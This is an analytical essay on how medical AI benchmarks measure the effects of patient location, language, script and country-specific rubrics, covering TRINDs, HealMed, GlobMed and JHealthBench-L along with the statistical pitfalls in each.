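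The TRINDs retellings may simply have been too tidy. In one, a girl complains of "awful headaches" but still lists her symptoms in the same order as the original case and mentions her domestic animals, which few people with a fever would think were relevant.

### When a new location should change the diagnosis

Moving the patients to San Francisco lowered Gemini Ultra's accuracy in every version that included a location. The drop was smallest when the case also gave all the symptoms and the risk factors. Based on this, Asiedu and colleagues warn that a tool that automatically detects a user's location could miss a disease the user caught while travelling.

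But a lower score can also reflect sound reasoning, as with the feverish patient moved from the malarial district to the city. Tsetse flies, which spread sleeping sickness, live in Africa, so a feverish, confused man who lives in San Francisco and hasn't travelled almost certainly has something else. Yet the reference answer stayed the same after the move.

If the move made 40 of the 52 diseases implausible, a perfect doctor would score 12 out of 52, or 23%. The San Francisco results can therefore show that a model responds to location, but not whether it responds well.

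The project that produced the original TRINDs questions had a better way to score such pairs. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, raters first decide whether the ideal answer should change, then whether the model's answers did change, and then whether the pair shows bias. In some of the 123 hand-made pairs, a new location changes the most likely diagnosis.

Physicians saw bias in 12.7% of the pairs they rated and health-equity experts in 18.3%. The equity experts were also more likely to think the ideal answers differed. Whether an answer should change is therefore a matter of judgement, and one clinician's opinion is probably not enough.

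*MedEinst* (2026) pairs control cases with "trap" cases that share almost all their text but have a different correct answer. In one pair, the patient's history changes from a collapsed lung to a blood clot in a deep vein, while the long description of symptoms stays the same. A model that relies on the familiar set of symptoms will probably get one of the two cases wrong.

The Uige patient would suit this design. In one version he lives in Uige, in another he lives in San Francisco and has never left California, and in a third he lives in San Francisco but has just spent two months in Uige. Clinicians would write a reference answer for each version. A model that diagnosed sleeping sickness in the first and third but not the second would show that it can use geography properly.

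Letting a model choose the change is riskier. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model had to make the smallest realistic change that would alter the answer to a question. Doubling a patient's weight worked because it raised the calculated heparin dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Changing a 24-year-old man to a woman did not alter the answer, although an automated judge gave the change full marks for plausibility.

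Even simply removing a detail can give results that are hard to interpret. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted or neutralised background details, such as the patient's travel, occupation or country, in 302 medical questions with images to test whether models were relying on these details instead of examining the image. When some models, including GPT-5.4, mentioned such a detail, their answers were more likely to change from right to wrong once it was removed.

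TRINDs treats the same pattern as good use of context. Both readings can be right, because travel history may be essential to one diagnosis but may give away the answer to a question meant to test whether a model can read a scan. Wang and colleagues point out that someone has to judge each question separately.

### Changing only the country

A newer experiment avoids part of the San Francisco problem by using patients whose disease status was already known from laboratory tests. In *Does Country Matter?*, Munira and Kabir (2026) used records from 284 adults in a rural part of Bangladesh, 112 of whom had early chronic kidney disease. They gave two small open models nine facts about each person, such as age group, diabetes and blood in the urine, and asked for a 1 (disease) or a 0 (no disease). They then replaced Bangladesh in the prompt with each of 25 other countries, changing nothing else.

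The analysis covers the 156 people whom both models had classified correctly as Bangladeshis, 65 with kidney disease and 91 without.

- With Norway or Iceland as the country, Qwen3 8B recognised 50 of the 65 patients with the disease, or 76.9%. With China, India, Spain or the United States it still recognised all 65.
- Mistral 7B missed only two patients, both with Iceland as the country. But with the United Arab Emirates it wrongly reported kidney disease in 20 of the 91 people without it.

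The changes don't match differences in how common kidney disease is across countries, which the model might reasonably have considered, particularly since it did not see the test results that define the disease. Qwen3 missed patients in Tonga and Mauritius, where the disease is relatively common, as well as in Norway and Iceland, where it is less common. Munira and Kabir conclude that the country names acted as signals unrelated to real differences in disease.

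The selection of patients does exaggerate the harm. Both models started at 100%, so changing the country could only lower their scores, and the analysis left out the 128 people whose classification might have improved. If the models' answers vary between runs, some of the losses could also be due to chance, and repeating the test with Bangladesh unchanged would show how many. But selection can't easily explain why Qwen3 misclassified 15 patients when the country was changed to Norway and none when it was changed to China.

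Neither model is close to the best available in 2026, so the size of the effect may be different in stronger models. Some evidence suggests that stronger models also respond to location. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash rated one patient's symptoms as about equally severe in six languages but gave different advice on where to seek care, apparently because it inferred a country from the language.

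### Comparisons with US examinations and with experts

Asiedu and colleagues say their results confirm a distribution shift because Gemini Ultra's 61.5% and MedLM's 47.9% are far below the scores reported on US examination questions. They give those scores as 90.2% for "GPT" and 91.1% for MedLM. The source they cite, *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), attributes the 91.1% to a different model, Med-Gemini-L 1.0. The 90.2% is GPT-4's score with an elaborate prompting method called MedPrompt.

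Unlike the models in TRINDs, Med-Gemini-L also answered each examination question several times, searched the web when its answers differed, and repeated this for up to four rounds. Without the searches, it scored 87.2%.

The two sets of results therefore differ in model, tools and diseases, as well as in whether the questions included answer options. Tropical diseases may well be harder for these models, but we can't tell from this comparison. A fair test would put both sets of questions to the same model in the same format.

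The comparison with human experts has different problems. Seven doctors and public health researchers answered the 52 seed cases in their own words and then 153 multiple-choice questions, in about five hours and without looking anything up. Asiedu and colleagues kept the five highest scorers on each part and combined their answers in four ways. To see how much the method of combining answers matters, suppose that each of five experts gets half the cases right, independently of the others.

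| How the five answers are combined | Expected score in the invented example | Gemini Ultra's result on the seed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five experts | 50% | Better |
| Right if most experts are right | 50% | Better |
| Right only if all five are right | 3% | Better |
| Right if at least one expert is right | 97% | Worse |

On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini Ultra did no better than the majority of experts. Asiedu considers the "at least one" score the most appropriate benchmark because it resembles a panel of specialists from different fields. But a panel can use a member's right answer only if it can recognize that the answer is right, so this score is too lenient, while the "all five" score is too strict. The average and majority scores are the most informative of the four, and the model beat both on the seed cases.

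That is an impressive result for recall. It doesn't show that Gemini Ultra would have been a better diagnostician, because a doctor in practice can check a guideline, examine the patient and order a test. Some seed cases can't be solved from a description alone. Both the model and the experts tended to answer hepatitis A when the reference answer was hepatitis E, and doctors need a blood test to tell the two diseases apart. One expert also objected to a case of smallpox, which no longer exists outside laboratories, so a doctor who saw that patient today would be right to suspect mpox.

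### Answers already in the prompt

The prompt that Asiedu and colleagues published contains two worked examples to show the model how to answer. One of them is the full description of the man from Uige, followed by the diagnosis of sleeping sickness. When the model was tested on this case, its prompt therefore already contained the answer.

This makes little difference to the overall score. If Gemini Ultra got 32 of the 52 seed cases right, removing this one would change its accuracy from 61.5% to 60.8%. But it makes the Uige results almost useless on their own. A model can copy the diagnosis from the example above when the same man appears in San Francisco, and also in the 200 or so model-written variants of his case.

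In a later experiment, Asiedu and colleagues put all the seed cases and their diagnoses into the prompt and tested Gemini on the model-written variants. Accuracy rose significantly, which they take to mean that "this gap can be rectified with intentional tuning."

The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because the prompt includes the original case each variant was made from, which has the same disease. In the set that changes only the patient's background, the symptoms are often the same too, so the model can find the answer in the prompt. The gain was smaller in the set that also changes the symptoms, which fits this explanation. The examples also reveal all 50 possible diagnoses, and choosing among those is easier than choosing among all diseases.

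The method can still be useful, since a clinic could reasonably give a model a reference list of local diseases, much as it gives its staff a handbook. But to find out whether the examples improve diagnosis more generally, researchers would have to put some of the diseases in the prompt and test the model on the others.

### How much information the variants add

The set of 2,635 new patients in clinical wording looks 50 times as large as the set of seed cases. It contains much less information than that, because variants of one case tend to be right or wrong together. If a model recognises sleeping sickness in the man from Uige, it will probably also recognise it in the woman from Idjwi. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise result:

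effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of variants, m is the number of variants per seed case, and r is the correlation between the scores of two variants of the same seed. An r of 0 means that success on one variant doesn't help predict success on another from the same seed, while an r of 1 means that the model gets either all of a seed's variants right or none of them.

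The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each score has variance v, the average of m independent scores has variance v/m. A correlation of r between the scores raises this to v(1 + (m − 1)r)/m. Averaging over k seed cases divides the variance by k, and since n = km, the result is v(1 + (m − 1)r)/n. This equals the variance of an average over n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent cases.

With 2,635 variants, about 51 per seed, the effective sample size depends heavily on r. The margins of error in the table assume 60% accuracy.

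| Correlation r | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,635 | ±2 points |
| 0.1 | about 440 | ±5 points |
| 0.5 | about 100 | ±10 points |
| 1 | 52 | ±13 points |

Asiedu and colleagues don't report r, but it is probably well above zero, because Gemini Ultra recognised some diseases, such as rabies and trachoma, much better than others.

Generating more variants would hardly help, because with 52 seed cases and r = 0.5, the effective size cannot exceed 52/0.5 = 104. Two hundred hand-written cases of different diseases would have about twice the effective size of the 2,635 variants.

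Asking a model the same question five times also adds no new patients, although it gives more information about the model's consistency. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang and colleagues correctly average the repeated answers to each question before calculating the uncertainty.

The adjustment is often smaller for experiments that compare two versions of the same case. It then depends on the correlation between the changes in score, and subtracting one version's score from the other's removes much of the difficulty that a seed's variants share. Model-written variants may therefore be more useful for measuring the effect of a changed detail than for estimating overall accuracy.

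### Chagas disease and visceral leishmaniasis

*Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy* (da Silva, Schwingel and colleagues, 2026) applied the paired design to 24 real, anonymised cases from a teaching hospital in Petrolina, Brazil. Twelve patients had Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, and 12 had visceral leishmaniasis, which causes long fevers and an enlarged liver and spleen. The researchers asked four models, in Portuguese, for the five most likely diagnoses and counted an answer as correct if the patient's disease was on the list.

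The researchers prompted the model to act as an experienced infectious-disease specialist and changed only the specialist's gender, from *médico* to *médica*. The patients stayed the same, so the study does not test whether models treat male and female patients differently.

| Model, tested July–August 2024 | Chagas disease: male / female specialist | Leishmaniasis: male / female specialist |
|---|---|---|
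| ChatGPT-4o | 12 / 12 of 12 | 10 / 11 of 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 / 7 | 9 / 10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 / 9 | 7 / 9 |
| Meditron-70B | 2 / 2 | 2 / 3 |

The female version did as well or better in every comparison, but the difference was never more than two patients and never statistically significant. With only 12 pairs, at least six answers would have to change, all in the same direction, to reach the usual 5% threshold in an exact test of hits and misses. Each model also answered only once per prompt, with settings that allow random variation. da Silva and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out a small effect and suggest using 50 to 100 pairs per disease.

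The differences between models are much larger. Meditron-70B, which had extra medical training, did far worse than the general models. The researchers suggest that its training material was mostly English and contained little about tropical diseases.

ChatGPT-4o's high scores are encouraging, but the prompt and cases contained strong hints. The prompt described a specialist in neglected tropical diseases, and each case named the patient's home, which was in a region where both infections are common. All 24 patients also had one of the two diseases, so a model that put both on every list would have scored 100%.

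As a partial check, five infectious-disease specialists judged whether each listed diagnosis was plausible for the patient. On average, they accepted 4.3 to 4.7 of ChatGPT-4o's five suggestions, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 of Meditron's. ChatGPT-4o was evidently doing more than repeating the names of two local diseases, but measuring how often it wrongly suggests those diseases would require testing it on patients with other illnesses.

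## The same medical questions in different languages

Researchers can also vary only the language of a test. They translate a set of medical questions, give a model both versions, and attribute any difference in score to the language. If the model scores lower in Zulu than in English, for example, harder diseases can't be the reason, because both sets cover the same ones. The method assumes that the translation kept the meaning and that the same answer is correct in both languages.

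### How translation errors imitate a language gap

Suppose that translation ruins some questions at random, for example by confusing two drugs. The score then falls even if the model reads the second language perfectly:

drop in accuracy = e × (a − g)

Here e is the share of questions that the translation ruined, a is the model's accuracy on the English versions, and g is its accuracy on the ruined ones. If the model scores 90% in English and guesses among four options on the ruined questions (25%), then ruining one question in ten lowers its score by 0.1 × (90 − 25) = 6.5 points.

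The best protection against translation errors is to have bilingual clinicians check every question, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper check is to translate the text back into English and measure how closely it matches the original. Bad translations can pass this check, because a translator that leaves difficult English words in place will score almost perfectly. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) examines whether high scores in lower-resource languages (those with little digital text and few labelled datasets) come from real translation or from leftover English. It also cites an earlier study of hospital discharge instructions, in which ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese but made more clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole. Translations may therefore be worst in the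 languages that models understand least, which would exaggerate the performance gap between languages.

### HealMed: nine languages, checked by experts

*HealMed* is the most careful attempt so far to separate the two problems. Its 1,000 examples consist of 300 multiple-choice exam questions, 300 questions about how a statement relates to a passage, and 400 open-ended questions. The examples were machine-translated from English into eight languages, and two medical experts then revised each translation. The team tested 14 models in 2026 and measured accuracy on the 600 questions with fixed answers.

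Mean accuracy was 2.1 to 3.8 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It was 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The table averages the published scores over the six sets of questions with fixed answers.

| Model | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 86.2% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
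| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 83.6% | 82.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 78.6% |
| o4-mini | 87.4% | 85.0% | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8% | 82.3% | 82.1% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.0% | 70.4% | 45.3% | 25.7% |
| Mean of all 14 models | 79.4% | 73.5% | 64.0% | 50.5% |

The average loss of 28.9 points in Zulu describes almost none of the models, since the five proprietary models lost about 9 points on average and the other nine about 40. That makes it little help in choosing a model for a clinic in KwaZulu-Natal. English scores are a poor guide too. Qwen2.5 72B beats Gemma 3 27B by 6 points in English but trails it by 24 in Zulu. The three models with extra medical training still scored 13.6 to 20.8 points lower in the lower-resource languages than in the higher-resource ones.

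That gap was only 1.9 to 5.5 points for the five proprietary models. This understates how much their performance varies by language, because the lower-resource group includes Thai, where models did about as well as in Japanese. The same five models scored 5.7 to 13.2 points lower in Zulu than in English.

Some of the losses among the weaker models probably have little to do with medicine. Qwen3 32B, with its thinking mode off, got one of 75 Zulu questions right in one examination set. Even with five options, random guessing would do that badly only about once in a million attempts. The prompt required a single-letter reply, and the model probably didn't give one. If so, it failed to follow Zulu instructions, but its score doesn't measure how much medicine it understood.

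Bad translation can't explain most of the 28.9-point loss in Zulu. The mean English score was 79.4%, so translation would have to ruin more than half of the questions to cause a loss that large. But the experts rated the original translations 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy on average and changed only 1.1% of the words, and the loss remained after their corrections.

### What the experts' revisions changed

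The HealMed team also ran the models on the unrevised machine translations. The experts' revisions changed scores by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. These averages use the size of each change, regardless of direction, after subtracting the change in English.

The team concludes that translation quality materially affects the results. This is plausible for Thai, where the experts changed 9.1% of the words. It is less convincing for Zulu, where the revisions were among the lightest but scores shifted the most. In German, the experts changed 12.1% of the words, but scores shifted less than in any of the three lower-resource languages. Some of the German edits only fixed formatting.

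Chance may account for much of the change in the Zulu scores. Each model answered each question once, with settings that allow random variation where the model supported them, and each examination set had only 75 questions. If 15 of the 75 answers changed between two runs on identical text, each as likely to become right as wrong, the score would move by about 4 points on average, up or down. The English text was the same in both versions, and its scores changed by a mean of only 0.2 points, but gains and losses can cancel in a mean. A better control would be to run the unrevised Zulu questions twice and measure how far the scores move.

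GPT-5.5 graded answers to the 400 open questions on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones. Across ten models, however, the share of answers scoring below 3 was 10.3% in English, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. The grader flagged wrong or nonstandard medical terms in about half of the Swahili answers and nearly two-thirds of the Zulu ones. Nearly a third of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed languages.

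The grader also tended to give higher scores on the machine-translated versions than on the expert-revised ones. With answers from five open models, this happened in 18 of 24 combinations of language and question set. The team suspects that the grader favours the literal wording of machine translation. The models may also write better answers to questions that still sound like English. Physicians would have to grade both sets of answers to separate the two explanations. The average shift was at most 0.12 points in any language, far less than the losses of 0.94 points in Swahili and 1.26 in Zulu.

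A bigger concern is that the grader may not be equally strict in every language. Medical experts scored 45 answers each in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The grader's average matched theirs almost exactly in Thai, but it was 0.44 points lower in Chinese and 0.76 lower in Japanese. The models' average scores in the five other higher-resource languages were only 0.09 to 0.27 points below English, so a difference in strictness could create or hide gaps of that size. HealMed has no such comparison for English, Swahili or Zulu, so the very large losses in open answers depend on a grader that nobody has checked in those languages.

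### GlobMed, and tests where English is the translation

Most of HealMed's translations came from GlobMed, a much larger collection that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*. GlobMed has over 800,000 entries in 20 languages. The team tested 56 models on 9,670 items in each of 12 languages, and repeated the test five times, which produced more than 32 million answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy, 77.25%, and the weakest model scored about 15%. Nearly all the models did worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the language of the original questions.

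A language model drafted each translation with help from a medical dictionary, and the draft was then criticised in a second pass and rewritten in a third. The dictionary had about 350,000 entries but covered only eight languages, none of them African. Experts rated samples of 300 items in each of six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Wolof. Wolof scores may therefore include more translation error than the others, and repeating the 9,670 questions five times does not reduce that error.

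GlobMed includes some questions originally written in Spanish. On the questions originally written in English, models scored significantly lower in most other languages, including major ones such as French and German, than in English. On those written in Spanish, the differences among major languages were notably smaller. Part of the usual English advantage may therefore come from English being the original and the other versions containing translation errors. The smaller differences could also arise because the Spanish examinations are less sensitive to language. Models scored far lower in the African languages on both sets of questions, which again suggests that they really are weaker in those languages.

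*Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) also started from a language other than English. Physicians in Nantes wrote 180 vignettes in French and translated them into English themselves. Two physicians scored each model's diagnosis and reasoning out of 18. If translation errors were the main problem, the models should have scored lower on the English versions.

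| Model | Tested | English advantage, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | September 2024 | 0.91 |
| BioMistral 7B | 2024 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | August 2024 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2025 | 0.37 |
| o3 | July 2025 | 0.08 (not significant) |

Four of the five models still did better in English, which is stronger evidence of a language effect than most translated tests provide. The effect was small, though, and mostly in the models' reasoning. Only Llama's final diagnoses were significantly less accurate in French. GPT-4 Turbo was credited with considering alternative diagnoses in 78% of its English assessments and 65% of its French ones. A doctor using a model to suggest diagnoses they had missed would notice that difference.

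The result for o3 is harder to interpret because its median score was 18 out of 18 in both languages, which leaves little room for a gap. The two raters also agreed poorly on o3's scores, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. They could see which language each answer was in, so their expectations may have influenced the scores. The gaps in this study are still small compared with the 15 points Gemini Ultra lost on the French version of TRINDs.

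*Cross-Linguistic Failures and Disparities in LLM Medical Reasoning* reports that five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, don't always score highest in English. But one of its two tests, XMedBench, takes its questions in several languages from separate local sources, so a higher score in one of those languages may only mean that its questions are easier.

### Health claims that are all true

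Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, covered more languages with a simpler task. They took 1,975 nutrition and health claims that British or EU regulators allow on food, such as that a mineral helps maintain normal bones. GPT-4o mini translated the claims into 20 other languages, and seven models judged whether the evidence supported each claim. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy were 96.2–97.3% in English, 97.3–98.2% in Portuguese, 91.2–92.9% in Korean and 87.8–89.8% in Persian.

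The differences are too large to be chance, but they may not measure accuracy in any useful sense. Every claim in this set is authorised, so a model that accepted everything would score 100%. A model that doesn't accept 11% of the claims in Persian and 3% in English may be worse at Persian, or it may be less likely to accept any claim in Persian and so also reject more false ones. Adding claims that regulators didn't authorise, which the registers also list, would distinguish the two explanations.

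Results on the same study's other dataset suggest that the models may agree too readily. The dataset contains 9,088 true and false public-health claims in English, and the models got between 28% and 44% of them wrong. In the full collection it was sampled from, about 63% of the claims labelled true or false are true. If the sample has a similar mix, a program that always answered "true" would be wrong about 37% of the time and would beat the weakest model.

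Garg and Fetzer checked their translations only by translating them back with the same model. The average similarity to the original was 0.91, where 1 means identical. They had also allowed the model to leave medical terms in English when no local equivalent existed, and those terms stay the same when translated back.

### Language as a clue to where the patient lives

A model may give different answers in two languages even when it understands both, because the language suggests where the patient lives. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* tested this with one invented 38-year-old patient who had a two-week headache, increasingly blurred vision and morning nausea. These symptoms can indicate dangerous pressure inside the skull. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the case 30 times in each of six languages. The paper then added a sentence placing the patient in the United States.

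| Language of the prompt | Sent to the emergency room, no location given | Sent to the emergency room, US location stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 0% | 46.7% |

The average severity rating stayed between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language when no location was given. Stating a location in the English prompt also changed the advice. The rate of emergency-room recommendations fell from 30% to 6.7% for a patient in Tokyo and to 0% for one in Mumbai.

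As a check on whether the Japanese version had lost some of the symptoms, the same model translated it into English and then rated the translation. The rate of emergency room recommendations rose from 0% to 36.7%, close to the original English version's 30%. The Japanese text evidently contained everything needed to recommend an emergency room, and the model understood it well enough to translate it.

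These controls are good evidence that the model treats language as a sign of location, but they don't show that location is the whole explanation. With the same US location stated, the rate ranged from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese. Before a location was added, Arabic had the same 30% rate as English, although few people would assume that an Arabic speaker lives in the United States. An explicit instruction about location may itself make the model more cautious. Adding "in Tokyo" to the Japanese prompt would test this, since the rate should stay near zero if the model had already assumed Japan. The results also come from one model and one patient, and no clinicians assessed what the right advice was.

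Inferring a patient's location from their language can help when the two match. People in Japan commonly go to a clinic first, so advice to do the same may serve a Japanese speaker in Osaka well. But how soon the patient is seen matters more than the type of facility. Possible pressure inside the skull is urgent in every country, and the experiment's "doctor appointment" category could mean an appointment this afternoon or three weeks from now.

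The patients most likely to be harmed are those whose language suggests the wrong location. A Hindi speaker in San Francisco may be told to book an appointment for symptoms that would sometimes send an English speaker to hospital. In much of Africa and South Asia, many people would type a health question in English. If the model responds as if they were in the United States, it may tell them to go to an emergency department when there is none within a day's travel.

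Stating the patient's location, which a triage service could ask for, is the obvious remedy, but it can have side effects, as Munira and Kabir's kidney disease experiment showed. A developer would need to check that the location changes where the model sends patients without distorting its diagnoses.

Professionals disagree about whether answers should vary with language at all. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between consistent answers and answers adapted to the culture of the language. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany chose consistency, while 57% in the United States chose adaptation. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country chose adaptation.

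The choice was somewhat artificial because it tied culture to language. As Bui and colleagues point out, a question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. It seems more sensible for referrals and the choice of guideline to depend on location, and for only the wording to depend on language. How a drug works should be the same everywhere. Bui and colleagues found no test that separates questions with one universal answer from those with local answers, so a translated test may penalise a model for giving correct local advice.

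### What translated questions leave out

Even a perfect translation produces text that few patients would write. Many people in India type their own language in Roman letters, with improvised spelling. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,153 WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organisation. About four in five of the Hindi messages and three in four of the Telugu ones were in Roman letters. One woman wrote "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", asking what she should and shouldn't do in her eighth month.

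Models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. They were scored out of 100, with penalties for both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4o scored 78.5 on messages in native scripts and 75.9 on those in Roman letters, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 80B scored 78.2 and 70.5. One model scored 24 points lower on Nepali messages when they were in Roman letters.

People who write in Roman letters may also ask different questions, so Khullar and colleagues ran two more tests. In the first, they kept the content the same by having GPT-4o translate 453 English health prompts into both scripts. Scores were 5.4 points lower on average in Roman letters. In the second, they converted the real Roman-letter messages into native script, which raised GPT-4o's score to 80.1 and Qwen's to 78.0. Spelling therefore seems to cause most of the gap. The 5.4-point drop may be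 larger in real use, since a model's Roman-letter spelling is probably more consistent than real users' spelling.

Most of the extra errors were fairly mild. Across four leading models, the share of non-emergencies labelled too vague rose from 12.8% to 25.2%, while the share of emergencies recognised barely changed, from 66.8% to 65.4%. A service that asks a follow-up question when a message is labelled too vague might lose little besides time. Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this organisation. They apply an average 8.6% penalty to about 23 million people, as though each would send one message to a model.

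Mixing languages is just as common and is also missing from most translated tests. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tests 19 models on instructions that mix English with Indian languages in Roman letters, and reports that accuracy drops sharply. Its instructions are general, so the size of the effect in medicine is unknown. Doctors mix languages too. A Thai clinician told the HealMed team that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation and that the English terms are clearer. A test written only in Thai could therefore look odd to Thai doctors.

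According to *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (2025), patients in India describe distress in idioms and metaphors that have no direct English or clinical equivalent. A test translated from English will miss these expressions because nothing in the original would prompt a translator to use them. Usage also varies within a language. *Designing Beyond Language* (2025), a study of people with limited English, includes reports of misunderstandings between Spanish speakers from different countries. One participant said that speakers of Q'anjob'al, a Mayan language of Guatemala, often struggle because telephone interpreters use words they can't understand.

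Translated test sets also keep the source country's choice of questions. HealMed's Zulu set includes items from American and Spanish examinations and questions that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Garg and Fetzer's Hindi and Persian claims are translations of claims that European regulators approved for European food. These sources are unlikely to cover whether a traditional remedy is safe to take with HIV drugs, or what to do when the nearest clinic has run out of insulin.

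Writing the questions directly in each language fixes the wording but may leave this problem in place. *CURE-Med* (2026) used a language model to compose questions independently in 13 languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, but told it to base them all on MedlinePlus, the US government's health information site for the public.

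## Which answer counts as correct in which country

The ambulance number is 119 in Japan and 192 in Brazil, so a Brazilian test question can be translated perfectly into Japanese and still have the wrong reference answer for Japan. Fixing this requires localisation, which means changing a test's content and reference answers to fit another country's health system. Localisation is hardest when models answer in their own words, because the rubric used to grade them may have a dozen or more criteria, any of which may be specific to one country.

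### How a rubric scores one answer

Suppose a man in Japan has sudden chest pain and asks a model what to do. The model tells him to call 119, not to drive himself to hospital, and to watch for other signs of a heart attack. The table shows this answer's scores on two versions of an invented rubric, one translated from a Brazilian original and one localised for Japan.

| Invented criterion | Points | Translated version | Localised version |
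|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call the emergency number (191, 192 or 193 in the translated version, 119 in the localised one) | +9 | 0 | 9 |
| Tells him not to drive | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lists other signs of a heart attack | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tells him to unlock the front door | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails to suggest taking aspirin (translated version only) | −4 | −4 | – |
| Points earned / maximum positive points | | 7/25 = 28% | 20/25 = 80% |

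*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind with 25 criteria. The same answer from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 on the translated rubric and 0.84 on the localised one, although the verdicts differed on only four criteria.

The case began as a Portuguese conversation in HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 5,000 conversations, which fall into seven themes. The largest, global health, has 1,098. Each criterion in the physicians' rubrics is worth between −10 and +10 points and concerns accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication or following instructions. A model grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a model's overall score is its average over the conversations. A single answer can score below zero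 if it contains enough mistakes.

OpenAI has published how often its models failed to adjust for global health context on a part of HealthBench limited to criteria on which physicians agreed. In the 2025 chart, the failure rate was 13.7% for GPT-4o, 10.3% for o4-mini, 7.1% for o1, 6.2% for o3, 5.3% for GPT-5-main, 0.5% for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 0.0% for GPT-5-thinking.

That is a large improvement, but 0.0% doesn't mean that GPT-5-thinking gave the right advice for every country. A response may account for the patient's distance from a hospital and still recommend a drug that nobody sells there. Only a criterion about that drug would detect the mistake, and the person writing it would have to know what local pharmacies stock.

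### Localising HealthBench for Japan

Hisada and colleagues (2025) translated HealthBench's conversations into Japanese without localising them, then graded the Japanese answers against the original English rubrics. GPT-4.1 scored 0.446, compared with OpenAI's published 0.479 for the original conversations. Its score for following instructions fell from 0.631 to 0.395, much further than its accuracy score, which fell from 0.604 to 0.536. The researchers think the grader applied the English wording too literally to appropriate Japanese answers. That is plausible, but GPT-4.1 may also have followed instructions less well in Japanese.

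They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to assess which parts of HealthBench would work in Japan. It classified 82.1% of the conversations as directly usable, but only 39.1% of the rubric criteria. These figures probably exaggerate the difference. The counts for the criteria add up to exactly 5,000, the number of conversations, so Gemini seems to have rated each rubric as a whole. A rubric with a dozen criteria would then count as needing adjustment even if only one of them named an American helpline.

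JHealthBench-L gives a better estimate because physicians examined every criterion. The team selected conversations in which patients or members of the public ask for advice, favouring those likely to need changes. The work had four steps:

1. GPT-5.5 translated each conversation and its rubric into Japanese.
2. GPT-5.5 searched the web for Japanese guidelines and drug information and drafted a localised version with citations. Its instructions did not let it add or delete criteria or change their points.
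3. A specialist compared the original, the translation and the draft. For each criterion, the specialist accepted one of the Japanese versions, rewrote it or deleted it.
4. Two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing where each criterion's wording came from, and a group that included physicians settled the remaining questions.

The finished test has 79 consultations and 1,022 criteria. About a third of the criteria (335) clearly needed changes specific to Japan. The others stayed the same, changed only in wording, had errors corrected or were hard to classify.

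The specialists accepted GPT-5.5's draft for 80.7% of the criteria, went back to the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4%. The reviewers then asked for changes to 5.0% of the accepted drafts and 14.1% of the plain translations. The drafts were evidently useful, but the acceptance rate may overstate their quality, since a specialist with about half an hour per case may accept a reasonable draft without considering what it leaves out. Asking some specialists to localise the same cases without a draft would show how much this matters.

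GPT-5.5 was good at replacing names, such as those of helplines, guidelines and drugs. It also tended to add detail, and its edited criteria were typically about 15% longer than the translations. The physicians were the ones who changed point values, split criteria that combined several requirements and removed duplicates. They also found five criteria that looked Japanese but rested on foreign assumptions. One kind of error was replacing a foreign institution with a Japanese one when the service doesn't exist in Japan.

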